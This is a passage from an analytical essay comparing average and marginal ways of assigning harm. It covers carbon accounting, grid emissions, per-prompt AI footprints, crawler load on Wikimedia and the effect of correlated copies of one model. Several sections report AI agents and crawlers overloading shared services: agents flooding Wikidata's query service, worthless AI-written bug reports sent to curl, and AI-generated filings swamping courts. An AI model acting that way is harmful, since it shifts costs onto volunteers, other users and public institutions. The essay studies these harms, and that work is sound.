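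Prices that recover the total cost don't necessarily lead to good decisions. Mirman, Tauman and Zang themselves recommend marginal values for choosing how much to produce. In the same volume, Theodore Groves considers a firm whose head office doesn't know how much its divisions value a shared service. He proves that no method of dividing the full cost can both induce the divisions to report their true demand and lead to the best level of service.

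The database example shows how large the loss can be even when nobody hides anything. Suppose each writer gains 700 units and each scanner gains 5,000. At prices of 500 and 4,500, every copy acts, and the total gain minus the harm is 2,300,000. If only the writers acted, it would be 6,300,000. But the first scanner to join them would add 9,000 units of harm and pay only 4,500 for a gain of 5,000. Under marginal charges, that scanner would stay out. Those charges would also keep writers out if only the scanners were acting, because a writer would have to pay 1,000 to gain 700. The total would then be 5,000,000.

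## The case for average footprints, and the reply from consequential accounting

An operator can divide the damage that occurred by the number of copies that acted, even without knowing how much harm fewer writers and scanners would have done. Environmental accountants have long done something similar. A product's carbon footprint is usually its share of emissions already measured or estimated, so calculating it doesn't require a model of what would have happened otherwise.

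Life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal, has two traditions. Attributional accounting divides an observed total among the activities that make it up. Consequential accounting estimates how the total changes because of a decision. Ecometrica's *Consequential and Attributional Approaches to LCA* (2008), a guide to biofuels for policymakers, warned that people who don't distinguish the two may use the wrong one or mix them in a single assessment.

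In the running example, a copy's attributional footprint is its average effect, 100 units, and the consequential effect of withdrawing it is its marginal effect, 0. The footprint predicts what an operator would save per copy by withdrawing all the copies, but not what the operator would save by withdrawing only one.

The main attraction of averages is that they add up to the total. Some practitioners hold that the attributional results for all products in the world should sum to the world's total impact. *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment* calls this the 100% rule and lists it among the points still in dispute. Dividing a total equally among identical contributors also gives each one its Shapley value. And an auditor can check an average against meter readings, but can't measure what would have happened otherwise.

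### An hour on an imaginary grid

Electricity shows how far the two methods can diverge. The figures below are invented and describe one hour on a small grid.

| Source | Output (MWh) | Emissions per MWh (kg of CO₂) | Total emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, hydro and nuclear | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Gas | 3,000 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Coal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Whole grid | 10,000 | 220 | 2,200 |

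A data centre that uses 100 MWh in this hour has an attributional footprint of 22 tonnes, which is its electricity use multiplied by the average emission rate. The wind, hydro, nuclear and coal plants are all running at full output, so a gas plant is the one that adjusts to demand. If the data centre had postponed the work, that plant would have generated 100 MWh less in that hour, and the hour's emissions would have been 40 tonnes lower.

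In another hour, the average footprint may exceed the consequential effect. If the wind farms can produce more than anyone needs and the grid operator has told some to switch off, the data centre uses wind power that would have gone to waste. Its consequential effect is then 0, even if a few gas plants are still running for other reasons and keep the average rate well above 0.

But the marginal rate can't replace the average rate in an inventory. If the grid's customers all used the marginal rate of 400 kg per MWh, they would together report 4,000 tonnes for an hour in which the power stations emitted 2,200.

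Batteries are a harder case for averages. Suppose a battery charges with 100 MWh of surplus wind power and later returns 85 MWh, which replaces gas and prevents 34 tonnes of emissions. An attributional inventory records only the 15 MWh the battery used up, or 3.3 tonnes at the average rate. *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) reports that some respondents to a recent consultation made this complaint. It was published by the GHG Protocol, whose standards most companies follow when they report greenhouse gas emissions.

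### Which plant runs and which plant gets built

The 40-tonne figure depends on the set of power stations staying the same. That assumption is reasonable for a decision about one hour, but a data centre that runs for twenty years also affects which power stations developers build. Suppose they meet its demand with new plants that supply 70% wind power and 30% gas. The long-run marginal rate is then 0.3 × 400 = 120 kg per MWh, which is below the average of 220, although the short-run rate of 400 was above it.

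Accountants call the short-run rate the operating margin and the long-run rate the build margin. The GHG Protocol's *Consequential Electricity-Sector Emissions Impacts* (2025), the document that opened the consultation, gives the example of an organisation that installs solar panels on its own site. At first the panels reduce the output of a nearby gas plant that emits about 800 lb of CO₂ per MWh. If the drop in demand lasts, it may cause a coal plant that emits about 2,000 lb per MWh to close. The panels' benefit depends on how much weight each effect gets.

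The GHG Protocol's existing guidelines tie the weight to reliability. A plant that planners can count on at peak times saves them from building another one, so it acts mainly on the build margin. When the grid is neither short of capacity nor oversupplied, the build-margin weight of a plant that can't guarantee its output is

capacity value / (rated capacity × capacity factor)

up to a maximum of 1. The capacity value is the output planners can rely on, and the capacity factor is average output as a fraction of the maximum. Suppose a 100 MW solar farm produces 20 MW on average and planners count on it for 8 MW. Its weight is 8/20 = 0.4. Other programmes use fixed weights, so the answer for the gas and coal plants above varies a great deal.

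| Rule | Weight on the build margin | Emissions avoided (lb of CO₂ per MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating margin only | 0 | 800 |
| UN Clean Development Mechanism default for wind and solar | 0.25 | 1,100 |
| GHG Protocol formula, with the invented figures above | 0.4 | 1,280 |
| GHG Protocol default for most plants without firm output | 0.5 | 1,400 |
| Build margin only | 1 | 2,000 |

For projects that grid planners hadn't anticipated, another proposal would use the operating margin rate for five years and the build margin rate afterwards.

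The public service has both margins too. If 10,000 requests arrive every day, the operator may buy more servers, and the marginal figure of 0 leaves out their cost.

### The dispute over biofuels

The best-known criticism of average footprints concerns fuel made from crops. In *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate Change Mitigation Benefits*, Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2013) objected that analysts present attributional results as though a policy based on them would deliver the calculated savings. For example, an analyst might find that a biofuel's footprint is 40% smaller than petrol's, and a government might then conclude that each litre it subsidises cuts emissions by 40%.

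Some invented numbers show what can go wrong. Suppose petrol emits 90 g of CO₂ per megajoule of energy over its life cycle and the biofuel emits 54 g. The 40% saving assumes that each megajoule of biofuel replaces a full megajoule of petrol. But extra fuel lowers the price, so drivers use more of it, and perhaps only 0.7 megajoules of petrol go unburned. If farmers elsewhere also clear forest to grow the food that the biofuel crop displaced, that might add 25 g. The change in emissions is then

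54 + 25 − 0.7 × 90 = +16 g

The subsidy raises emissions, even though both footprints were correct.

Plevin and colleagues thought consequential assessment was conceptually better, but they didn't claim it could produce definitive numbers. Its results depend on assumptions about prices, land and future policy. They recommended using it to look for policies that hold up under many such assumptions.

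The International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Life Cycle Assessment Misleads Policy Makers* lists three critical or qualifying letters, by Edgar Hertwich, by Miguel Brandão and colleagues, and by Bruce Dale and Seungdo Kim. Dale and Kim asked in their title whether anyone can test consequential predictions in the real world. Sangwon Suh and Yi Yang argued in *On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA* that a model doesn't capture every consequence just because it aims to, so the "consequential" label alone is no reason to trust it. Plevin and colleagues replied to the letters in 2014, and then to Suh and Yang.

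The point about testing is a good one, but it also applies to averages when they are used as predictions. Someone who uses an average footprint to forecast a policy's effect is also making a claim about a world nobody will observe, and is assuming that emissions change in proportion to output.

Averages may be more useful for other purposes. *Coupling attributional and consequential LCA* describes Anne-Marie Tillman's argument from 2000 that attributional assessment could help people find possible improvements. If one stage of production accounts for most of a product's footprint, that is a sensible place to look for savings. Calculating how much a particular change would save then requires a separate, consequential assessment. Tillman also worried that the systems a decision affects are hard to identify.

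### New rules for purchased electricity

Companies now face the same choice in their climate reports. The GHG Protocol's Scope 2 rules, which cover purchased electricity, require companies with contracts or certificates for their power to report two figures. The location-based figure uses the average emission rate of the local grid, and the market-based figure uses the rate of the electricity the company has bought by contract.

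A company that uses 1,000 MWh on the imaginary grid would report 220 tonnes by the first method. If it bought certificates for 1,000 MWh from a wind farm, it would report 0 tonnes by the second. Both figures are attributional. If the wind farm was already running and would have kept running anyway, the purchase gives the company a claim to clean power that another customer could have had, and the grid emits as much as before. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Technical Working Group Progress Update* acknowledges that inventory totals don't directly represent changes in emissions to the atmosphere.

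A revision proposed in October 2025 would tighten the market-based method by requiring large organisations to match their certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, with clean power from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it. A factory that runs at night could no longer cover its use with certificates from midday solar power. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries and low support for both requirements as proposed. Of the 909 respondents who addressed hourly matching, 70% gave it little or no support, according to OneStop ESG's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* (2026).

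Hourly matching would still divide up emissions, only more precisely. An expert subgroup had also proposed that companies routinely report marginal emissions. The *Summary of ISB Meeting* records that in July 2025 the GHG Protocol's standards board declined to put this proposal forward for consultation alongside the inventory rules, and passed the work to a group that deals with the effects of companies' actions. A separate consultation then asked about a formula that multiplies each megawatt-hour of clean power a company procures by the marginal emission rate at that time and place. Of 133 respondents, 84 thought the formula inappropriate.

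Many of them complained about the amount of data required. Others called the formula one-sided, because it counted the emissions a company avoids by procuring clean power but not those it causes by using electricity. The subgroup had wanted to subtract one from the other. Suppose a company uses 1,000 MWh in the evening, when a gas plant meets the extra demand and emits 400 kg per MWh. It also buys 1,000 MWh from a new solar farm whose midday output mostly displaces other solar power and avoids only 100 kg per MWh. The company causes 400 tonnes of emissions and avoids 100, so its net effect is 300 tonnes of additional emissions, but the one-sided formula would let it report a benefit of 100 tonnes.

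Respondents also raised problems that resemble those of the counterfactual impact penalty. The utility, the buyer and the owner of a battery might each claim the same avoided emissions, just as each of several contributors can have a marginal effect equal to the whole harm. If accountants recalculate the baseline every year, a project that helps clean up the grid seems to achieve less and less, so several respondents suggested setting the baseline once, when the project starts.

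A project that would have gone ahead anyway avoids no emissions. Programmes therefore test for additionality, or whether the incentive caused the project. Of the respondents who rated a test that excludes projects already required by law, 64% wanted it to be mandatory. About half wanted a mandatory test of whether the incentive came before the decision to build. Neither test shows what would have happened without the incentive, and according to GHG Protocol's own project guidance, stricter rules accept fewer false claims but also reject more genuine projects.

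By July 2026 the standards board was moving towards separate figures for separate claims. In an informal poll, recorded in GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), a supermajority supported developing two market-based metrics. One reflects the view that certificates should match electricity use in time and place and should finance new capacity, and the other the view that looser rules attract more buyers and more money to renewable energy. Companies would report their effects on emissions separately from both metrics. GHG Protocol expects to release a draft of the combined corporate standard for comment in the second quarter of 2027, and Terrascope's *GHG Protocol and ISO merger* gives the end of 2028 as the target for publication.

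The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, isn't waiting. It will require major energy users to disclose how closely renewable generation matches their electricity use each hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026).

### What one prompt emits

Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) estimated that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emits 0.03 g of CO₂-equivalent. The energy figure covers the AI chips, the processors and memory that support them, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, and overheads such as cooling. It excludes training, the user's device and the external network. The emissions figure also includes a share of the emissions from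 making the hardware.

This figure is attributional because Google divided a running system's energy use among the prompts it served. Roughly a tenth of the 0.24 watt-hours goes to idle machines, which would have stood ready even without any particular prompt. The carbon figure uses the market-based method, so it reflects Google's clean-energy purchases. On the imaginary grid, generating 0.24 watt-hours would emit about 0.05 g at the average rate and 0.10 g if a gas plant supplied the extra power, excluding hardware.

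Mistral, a French AI company, published a life-cycle study of its model Mistral Large 2 in July 2025. A 400-token response, about a page of text, had a footprint of 1.14 g of CO₂-equivalent and 45 millilitres of water, excluding the user's device. Training the model and running it for 18 months had produced 20,400 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent. Mistral calls the figure for one response "marginal", meaning only that the response is counted separately from training. In the terms used here the figure is an average, because the company didn't compare a world with the response to a world without it.

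| Figure | Type | Training included? | Electricity or emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, median Gemini text prompt | Attributional | No | 0.24 Wh, 0.03 g |
| Mistral, 400-token response | Attributional, though Mistral calls it marginal | No | 1.14 g |
| Mistral Large 2, training and 18 months of use | Attributional total | Yes | 20,400 tonnes |

Mistral's figure for one response is 38 times Google's, but the two companies measured different units of work and set different boundaries on what they counted, so the ratio doesn't mean that Mistral's model is 38 times as polluting.

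Multiplying either figure by billions of prompts is less informative than it looks. At Google's figure, a billion prompts a day would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year and emit about 11,000 tonnes. But Google's figure is a median, and multiplying a median by the number of prompts doesn't reliably give the total. If 90 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and 10 long ones use 10 watt-hours each, the median is 0.24 and the mean is about 1.2, so an estimate based on the median would be about a fifth of the true total. Long tasks by AI agents could skew the distribution in this way.

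Other estimates start with total consumption or emissions. *Data centres' electricity consumption rivals that of some US states* (Sustainability Online, 2026) reports that Harvard researchers found the largest American data centres used between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours over 12 months. *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (The Energy Mix, 2026) reports that the 400 largest emitted more in a year than Denmark, even before the AI boom had really begun. A billion median prompts a day would account for about a thousandth of the electricity in the Harvard estimate. AI's share lies somewhere between that thousandth and the whole total, because the prompt figure leaves out training, images, video and every other company's models, while the data centres also do plenty of other work.

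Even a correct total doesn't measure how much would be saved if people sent fewer prompts. If one person stops, the idle machines stay on, the hardware already exists and training is over, so the saving is probably smaller than the average footprint of their prompts. If a billion prompts a day stopped for good, the company might cancel a data centre, and the saving would depend on which power plants were then not built. More prompts can also lead a company to train a larger successor, and a figure for one prompt doesn't include that effect.

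### Two ways to assign climate damage

The philosopher John Nolt applied the attributional method to people. As Barry and Øverland describe it, in 2011 he estimated the harm that all American emissions would do, divided it by the number of Americans, and concluded that the average American's emissions are responsible for the death or suffering of two future people.

Barry and Øverland reply that the division is compatible with no single American making any difference. Each could vanish from the earth, they write, without saving two people from an early death. They grant that the figure may have other moral uses. They also grant that John Broome may be right that one person's lifetime emissions, about 800 tonnes in a rich country, very probably make a difference to some harm.

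Their objection shows that Nolt's figure isn't evidence of what one person changes, but the figure could still be a correct estimate of it. If harm rose in proportion to emissions, the average and marginal effects would be equal, and two people would be the right figure for both. But Nolt's arithmetic would give the same result if all the harm occurred at a single threshold, so it can't show which case is real.

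In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025), Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin tried to measure what individual contributors change. They ran a simple climate model with all historical emissions, then again without one fossil-fuel producer's emissions, which included those from burning the fuel it sold. They used the difference in global temperature to estimate how much hotter the five hottest days of the year became in each region, and how much economic growth was lost as a result. They found that Chevron's emissions had very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. For all 111 producers they studied, the losses came to about $28 trillion.

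This leave-one-out method measures marginal effects, which need not add up to the total damage. Suppose 25 equal producers cause all the warming and damage is proportional to the square of total emissions. Without one producer, emissions are 96% as high and damage is 0.96² = 92.16% as high, so each producer's marginal effect is 7.84% of the total damage. The 25 effects add up to 196%. If damage is instead proportional to emissions, each effect is 4% and they add up to 100%.

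The first two steps of Callahan and Mankin's chain are nearly proportional. Warming rises almost in proportion to cumulative CO₂ emissions, and their method scales regional heat with global temperature. The economic step is less simple, because the same increase in extreme heat does more damage in regions that are already warm. Their results for single producers should therefore roughly add up, but a court would have to rescale them to divide a bill exactly.

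The method also holds every other producer's output fixed. If Chevron had never sold any oil, prices would have been higher and its rivals would have sold more, so the world would have avoided only part of Chevron's emissions. A full consequential account would subtract the emissions that rivals would have produced instead. This subtraction would lower the estimate of what Chevron's existence changed, and the estimate for each of its rivals.

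## Does harm rise faster or slower as copies are added?

The fossil-fuel producers' marginal effects added up to more than the total damage when damage grew faster than emissions. For identical copies, a single exponent describes how fast harm grows with the number of copies and determines whether a charge based on marginal harm is higher or lower than one based on average harm.

### The marginal effect as a multiple of the average

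Suppose that n copies together do harm

D(n) = c × n^p

where c sets the scale and p sets how fast harm grows. Doubling the number of copies quadruples the harm if p = 2, doubles it if p = 1, and raises it by only 41% if p = 0.5. The average effect is D(n)/n = c × n^(p−1). When there are many copies, the marginal effect of one is close to the slope of the curve, which is p × c × n^(p−1). Dividing the slope by the average leaves p, so

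marginal effect ≈ p × average effect

and the marginal effects of all n copies add up to about p times the total harm. In the table, c is chosen so that 10,000 copies always do 1,000,000 units of harm.

| p | Average effect | Marginal effect | Sum of marginal effects | Harm avoided if half the copies stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | about 200 | about 2,000,000 | 750,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
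| 0.5 | 100 | about 50 | about 500,000 | 293,000 |

The last column shows that the marginal effect is a good forecast only for small changes. With p = 2, withdrawing one copy prevents 200 units of harm, withdrawing 5,000 prevents 150 per copy, and withdrawing all 10,000 prevents 100 per copy.

Real damage curves rarely follow an exact power, but p can still be defined at each point as the percentage by which harm rises when the number of copies rises by 1%, which economists call an elasticity. If a service fails at 6,000 requests and receives 10,000, p is 0, and so is the marginal effect.

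### Which charge leads to the best number of copies

If p = 2 and each copy gains 150 units by acting, the gains minus the harm come to 150n − 0.01n², which peaks at 562,500 when 7,500 copies act. Marginal charges lead to exactly this number, because the 7,500th copy adds 149.99 units of harm, just under its gain, and the next would add 150.01. If all 10,000 start out acting, each faces a charge of about 200, and copies stop until 7,500 are left.

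Average charges are too low here. With 10,000 copies acting, each is charged 100 and gains 150, so none stops, and the total net gain is 500,000 instead of 562,500. If 15,000 copies were available, all would act, the average charge would be 150, and the harm would cancel the entire gain.

With p = 0.5 and a gain of 80 units per copy, the 10,000 copies gain 800,000 units and do 1,000,000 units of harm, so it would be better if none of them acted. Having fewer copies act doesn't help, because the first copy alone does 10,000 units of harm. Average charges solve the problem. The charge is 100 units per copy, more than the gain of 80, so copies start to stop. As they do, the average rises, which gives the rest more reason to stop. The marginal charge is only 50 units per copy, so under marginal charges all 10,000 continue and the loss of 200,000 units persists.

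Using the average charge in effect means comparing the current number of copies with zero, while using the marginal charge means comparing it with one fewer. If each copy adds more harm than the last (a convex curve), the best number is often between none and all, and comparing neighbouring numbers finds it. If each copy adds less harm than the last (a concave curve), the best number is always none or all, and comparing neighbouring numbers can miss it.

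Average charges can also lead to a bad outcome on a concave curve if all the copies start out idle. If the gain per copy were 110, the best outcome would be for all 10,000 to act, for a net total of 100,000. But the first to act would be charged 10,000 under either rule, so none would start.

### A queue near its limit

Congestion is the most familiar source of convex harm. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests per second on average and receives 90. If requests arrive at random and the time needed to serve each one varies randomly in the standard textbook way, the average time a request spends in the system, including its own service, is

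1/(100 − 90) = 0.1 seconds

With 90 requests arriving per second and each staying for 0.1 seconds, there are 9 in the system on average. In general, if μ is the number of requests the server can handle per second and λ is the number that arrive, the average number in the system is λ/(μ − λ). Its slope gives the total time that one more request costs everyone:

μ/(μ − λ)² = 100/10² = 1 second

The extra request spends 0.1 seconds in the system. It also delays roughly 90 later requests by about 0.01 seconds each, which accounts for the other 0.9 seconds.

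| Requests per second | Average time in the system | Total cost of one more request | Ratio (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 2 |
| 90 | 0.1 seconds | 1 second | 10 |
| 95 | 0.2 seconds | 4 seconds | 20 |
| 99 | 1 second | 100 seconds | 100 |

The ratio is one divided by the fraction of capacity that is still free. People in a queue already bear something like an average charge, since each waits the average time, but they don't bear the delay they cause others. A software agent unaffected by waiting bears neither.

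The harm from the copies also depends on how much other traffic there is. Suppose people send 80 of the 90 requests per second and AI copies send 10. Without the copies, the average time would be 0.05 seconds and there would be 4 requests in the system instead of 9. Together, the copies add 5 seconds of total time for every 10 requests they send, or 0.5 seconds per request. That is five times the average time in the system and half the total time that one more request would add. If people sent only 40 requests per second, the copies' 10 requests would add about 0.03 seconds each.

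### Why the curve must flatten

Harm can't rise faster and faster forever if there is a limit to what the victims can lose. The economist David Starrett made this point in 1972 in *Fundamental Nonconvexities in the Theory of Externalities*. A business harmed by pollution can close, so the most it can lose is what it would otherwise have earned. A rising curve that never gets less steep eventually passes any limit, so the damage curve must flatten somewhere.

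Starrett showed that this can leave a market in permission to pollute with no price that balances supply and demand. Once a business has closed, more pollution costs it nothing, so it would want to sell unlimited permission at any price above zero. A website that has already gone offline would want to do the same if it could sell AI companies the right to send it requests.

A curve that is convex at first and later flattens is therefore a more realistic model than a single power. One example is

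D(n) = 1,000,000 × n²/(n² + 5,000²)

which starts out like p = 2 and never exceeds 1,000,000.

| Copies | Total harm | Average effect | Marginal effect | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38,000 | 38 | 74 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 | 500,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 800,000 | 80 | 32 | 0.4 |
| 20,000 | 941,000 | 47 | 6 | 0.1 |

Suppose there are 10,000 copies and each gains 50 units by acting. If all of them act, they lose 300,000 units overall, but a marginal charge of 32 gives no copy a reason to stop because it is less than the 50 it gains. An average charge of 80 does give them a reason, and copies stop until about 1,340 are left, where the harm cancels the gains. The best number is about 650. Marginal charges would reduce the number of acting copies from 1,340 to 650, but would not reduce it from 10,000. So a designer who knew this curve could use average charges to move the copies off its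 flat part and then switch to marginal charges.

### Estimating the slope from past results

Designers usually don't know the curve and have to estimate it from experience. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) criticise how charity evaluators do this in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. They argue that the evaluators typically divide a programme's past benefits by its costs, or the latest change in benefits by the latest change in costs, and assume that the next dollar will do about as well. They call this "myopic marginalism".

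Judging the effect of the next unit by the last works for mosquito nets, because each extra net does about as much good as the one before. It fails when the benefit comes only after enough units have been added. In one example, a farmer has to move lumps of hardened magma that take two people to lift. One worker alone can't move any, so a farmer who judged the next worker by the first would never hire anyone. Social norms can behave the same way. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority of families had stopped. The first families to stop were worse off, and nearly all the benefit came at the tipping point.

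The same mistake is possible with harm. An operator who measured the delay added by one more request at 50 requests per second would find 0.04 seconds, but at 90 per second the added delay would be 25 times as long. A long record of harmless growth is weak evidence that further growth will be harmless, because a convex curve starts out nearly flat.

Côté and Steuwer think that Shapley values would in principle give the right answer for lumpy benefits, but that computing them requires knowing where the tipping point is. Dividing a known total among identical contributors doesn't require this, because their shares are equal wherever the tipping point lies. The objection is stronger before the result is known. Someone deciding whether to fund a campaign needs to know whether it will reach the tipping point, and they can't work that out from the fact that contributors would share any success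 equally.

Their criticism is also of a method of estimation, so it doesn't refute the marginal view itself. A donor who is unsure where the tipping point is can still average over the possibilities, as in the chicken examples, though evidence for the probabilities is hard to find.

### Crawlers and Wikipedia

The best-documented damage from many small automated actions is to websites. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports data from the company 51Degrees showing that visits from bots collecting material for AI rose by more than 60% in a year. But traffic figures alone don't measure how much harm each visit does.

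The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated programs (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*). Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. Per page view, bots therefore generated at least three times as much expensive traffic as people did.

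The difference comes from caching. When someone requests an article, Wikimedia stores a copy in a nearby data centre and can then serve later readers with fewer resources. People tend to read the same popular pages, while crawlers read everything, so crawlers' requests more often go to a main data centre.

This suggests that the curve's shape depends on what the copies request. If 10,000 copies request the same page, the first request takes the server much more work than the rest, so the total load grows more slowly than the number of copies. If each requests a different obscure page, the load is roughly proportional to the number of copies. Both conclusions are inferences from how caches work, since Wikimedia hasn't published a curve. News is an exception to the first case. Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, explain that during a big event, editors keep changing the article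 everyone is reading, and each change makes the cached versions out of date.

One incident points to convex harm. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which Wikimedia could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, which doubled network traffic. This filled a few of Wikimedia's internet connections for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Mueller and colleagues say that the surge shouldn't have caused problems, but that growth in automated downloads had left less room for it.

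For example, suppose a connection can carry 240 units and normally carries 100. A surge of 100 more fits. If crawlers raise the normal load to 150, the same surge exceeds the limit by 10. The crawlers' extra 50 units cause the overload, even though they do no visible harm on an ordinary day. But a single incident can't show how much pages would have slowed down with half as many crawlers.

Part of the cost also comes from how the crawlers collect files. In a comment on the post, a Wikipedia editor pointed out that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted them all had to request them one by one. Mueller replied that crawlers also scrape material that is available in bulk.

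### The Wikidata outages

Outsiders can search Wikidata, Wikimedia's free database of facts, through a query service that works from copies of the database. These copies can fall behind. According to Wikimedia Foundation's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025), once the delay passes ten minutes, users may get slow responses or errors, and Wikimedia tells bots that edit Wikidata to slow down. So harm can spread from people who query the database to people who edit it. Staff who investigated that day's overload found no obviously abusive traffic with their usual tools, so it can't be counted as damage by AI.

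According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), Wikimedia said that OpenAI's agents had sent its servers millions of requests, including hundreds of thousands of queries to this service. During an outage in May 2026, half of outside queries timed out, and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. Wikimedia said only that the agents' traffic may have contributed to the outage, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) also reports.

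After a 2026 incident on the query service, Wikimedia Foundation staff recorded that timeouts returned to their usual rate after staff blocked requests matching the scrapers' signatures. This is good evidence that the scrapers together were causing timeouts, but it shows the timeout rate at only two levels of scraper traffic, all of it and none of it. Blocking a single query might have changed nothing, or it might have saved many others from timing out. Wikimedia would have had to block the scrapers in stages and record the timeouts at each stage to find out which.

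Smaller sites have less capacity to spare. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that many open-source projects are struggling with aggressive crawlers. If their servers are already close to capacity, the queue example suggests that the same number of requests would do far more damage to them than to Wikimedia.

### Bug reports and volunteers' time

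Sometimes the scarce resource is a person's attention. The developers of curl, a free data transfer tool used by a vast number of other programs, rely on outsiders to report security flaws. In a July 2025 blog post, *Death by a thousand slops*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project was getting about two security reports a week. About a fifth were worthless text written by AI, and only about 5% of all reports that year identified a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours.

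By those figures, a false report takes an average of between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. At two reports a week, each additional report probably takes about the same, because the team reads each one separately. But if many copies of a model report the same imaginary flaw, the team can reject the later reports quickly, so harm would rise more slowly as reports are added. If reports take up all the volunteers' time, each new one delays the discovery of real flaws, and harm would rise faster. Stenberg's figures don't show either effect, though the project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

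### Institutions built for human-scale input

Courts and public offices have often relied on the effort of writing a submission to limit how many they receive. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that AI can make it easy to produce enough comments, applications and legal filings to overwhelm institutions that depend on this limit, even if each submission is permissible.

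Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for evidence in 12 countries and found 84 cases in 11 of them. They included a case only if an official or another reputable source linked a surge in demand to AI. In 58 cases, government officials made the link. German social courts, for instance, largely attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims.

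The load depends on the length and complexity of submissions as well as their number. Schmitz and colleagues found that submissions had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. Some letters to the German courts ran to over 4,000 pages. A damage curve that counts each submission as one unit would miss most of this, just as page-view counts understate what crawlers cost.

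Schmitz and colleagues also note that many services run close to capacity, which makes convex harm likely. Suppose a court can decide 100 cases a month and receives 80. A 20% rise brings the caseload to 96, which the court can still handle. A 55% rise brings it to 124, and the backlog grows by 24 cases every month. Each further case then delays all the cases behind it until the court catches up.

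The data don't establish that this is happening. Schmitz and colleagues describe the harm so far as moderate and say that their method doesn't support causal or quantitative claims. Some of the surges began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The collection includes only cases that involved strain, so it leaves out services that absorbed extra demand without trouble, and estimating p would require those too.

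Governments can also change how fast harm rises as copies are added. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, which would reduce the number of requests but not the work of answering each one. In Germany and Japan, officials dismissed responses to public consultations in batches. Another response that fits an existing batch takes almost no work to process, so the officials' workload levels off. The remaining harm falls on people whose own comments are dismissed with the rest.

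## Do copies of one model act independently?

The damage curve gives the harm for every possible number of copies that act, but a copy's expected effect also depends on which numbers can occur. If copies choose independently, the total stays close to its average and can take any value near it. Copies of one model share their weights and often their instructions, so their totals may be distributed quite differently.

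Suppose all 10,000 copies receive the same prompt and run without randomness, so that on a given day either all of them send a request or none does. The number of other copies sending is then always 0 or 9,999. A copy's own request would bring the service down only if exactly 5,999 others were sending, so its chance of being pivotal is 0. The same holds for any threshold from 2 to 9,999. Under a penalty based on expected effects, every copy therefore keeps its 5 units, and the service fails on the days when they all send.

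The service may survive in this case, unlike when every copy is certain to send, and the copies' shared behaviour determines whether it does.

### Influence and effect

Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, separated two quantities that are equal when voters choose independently. A voter's influence is the probability that the vote is pivotal. A voter's effect is

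P(candidate wins | this voter supports her) − P(candidate wins | this voter opposes her)

If at least three people vote and they all vote alike, every influence is 0 and every effect is 1. The effect is a rescaled correlation, because if a voter supports the candidate with probability p, the covariance between the vote and the result is p(1 − p) times the effect.

A copy's effect on the public service is how much more likely the service is to fail when that copy sends than when it doesn't.

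### A tendency that changes from day to day

Most real copies probably fall between acting independently and all acting the same way. Suppose that on any given day, each copy sends with the same probability t, independently of the others, and that t changes from day to day with the news or the wording of the copies' instructions.

Häggström and colleagues use a model like this to show how much a shared tendency matters. If t is equally likely to be anything from 0.1 to 1, each voter supports the better candidate 55% of the time, but she wins only about 56% of elections, however many people vote. A large electorate of independent voters who each had a 55% chance of supporting her would elect her almost every time.

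In the next table, each copy sends on 60% of days overall, and only the pattern of t differs. The correlation between two copies is the variance of t divided by 0.6 × 0.4.

| Shared tendency t | Correlation between two copies | Influence × damage | Effect × damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.014 | 500 | 104,000 |
| Anywhere from 0.2 to 1 | 0.22 | 125 | 417,000 |
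| 0.3 on half the days, 0.9 on the rest | 0.38 | practically 0 | 625,000 |
| 0 on 40% of days, 1 on the rest | 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

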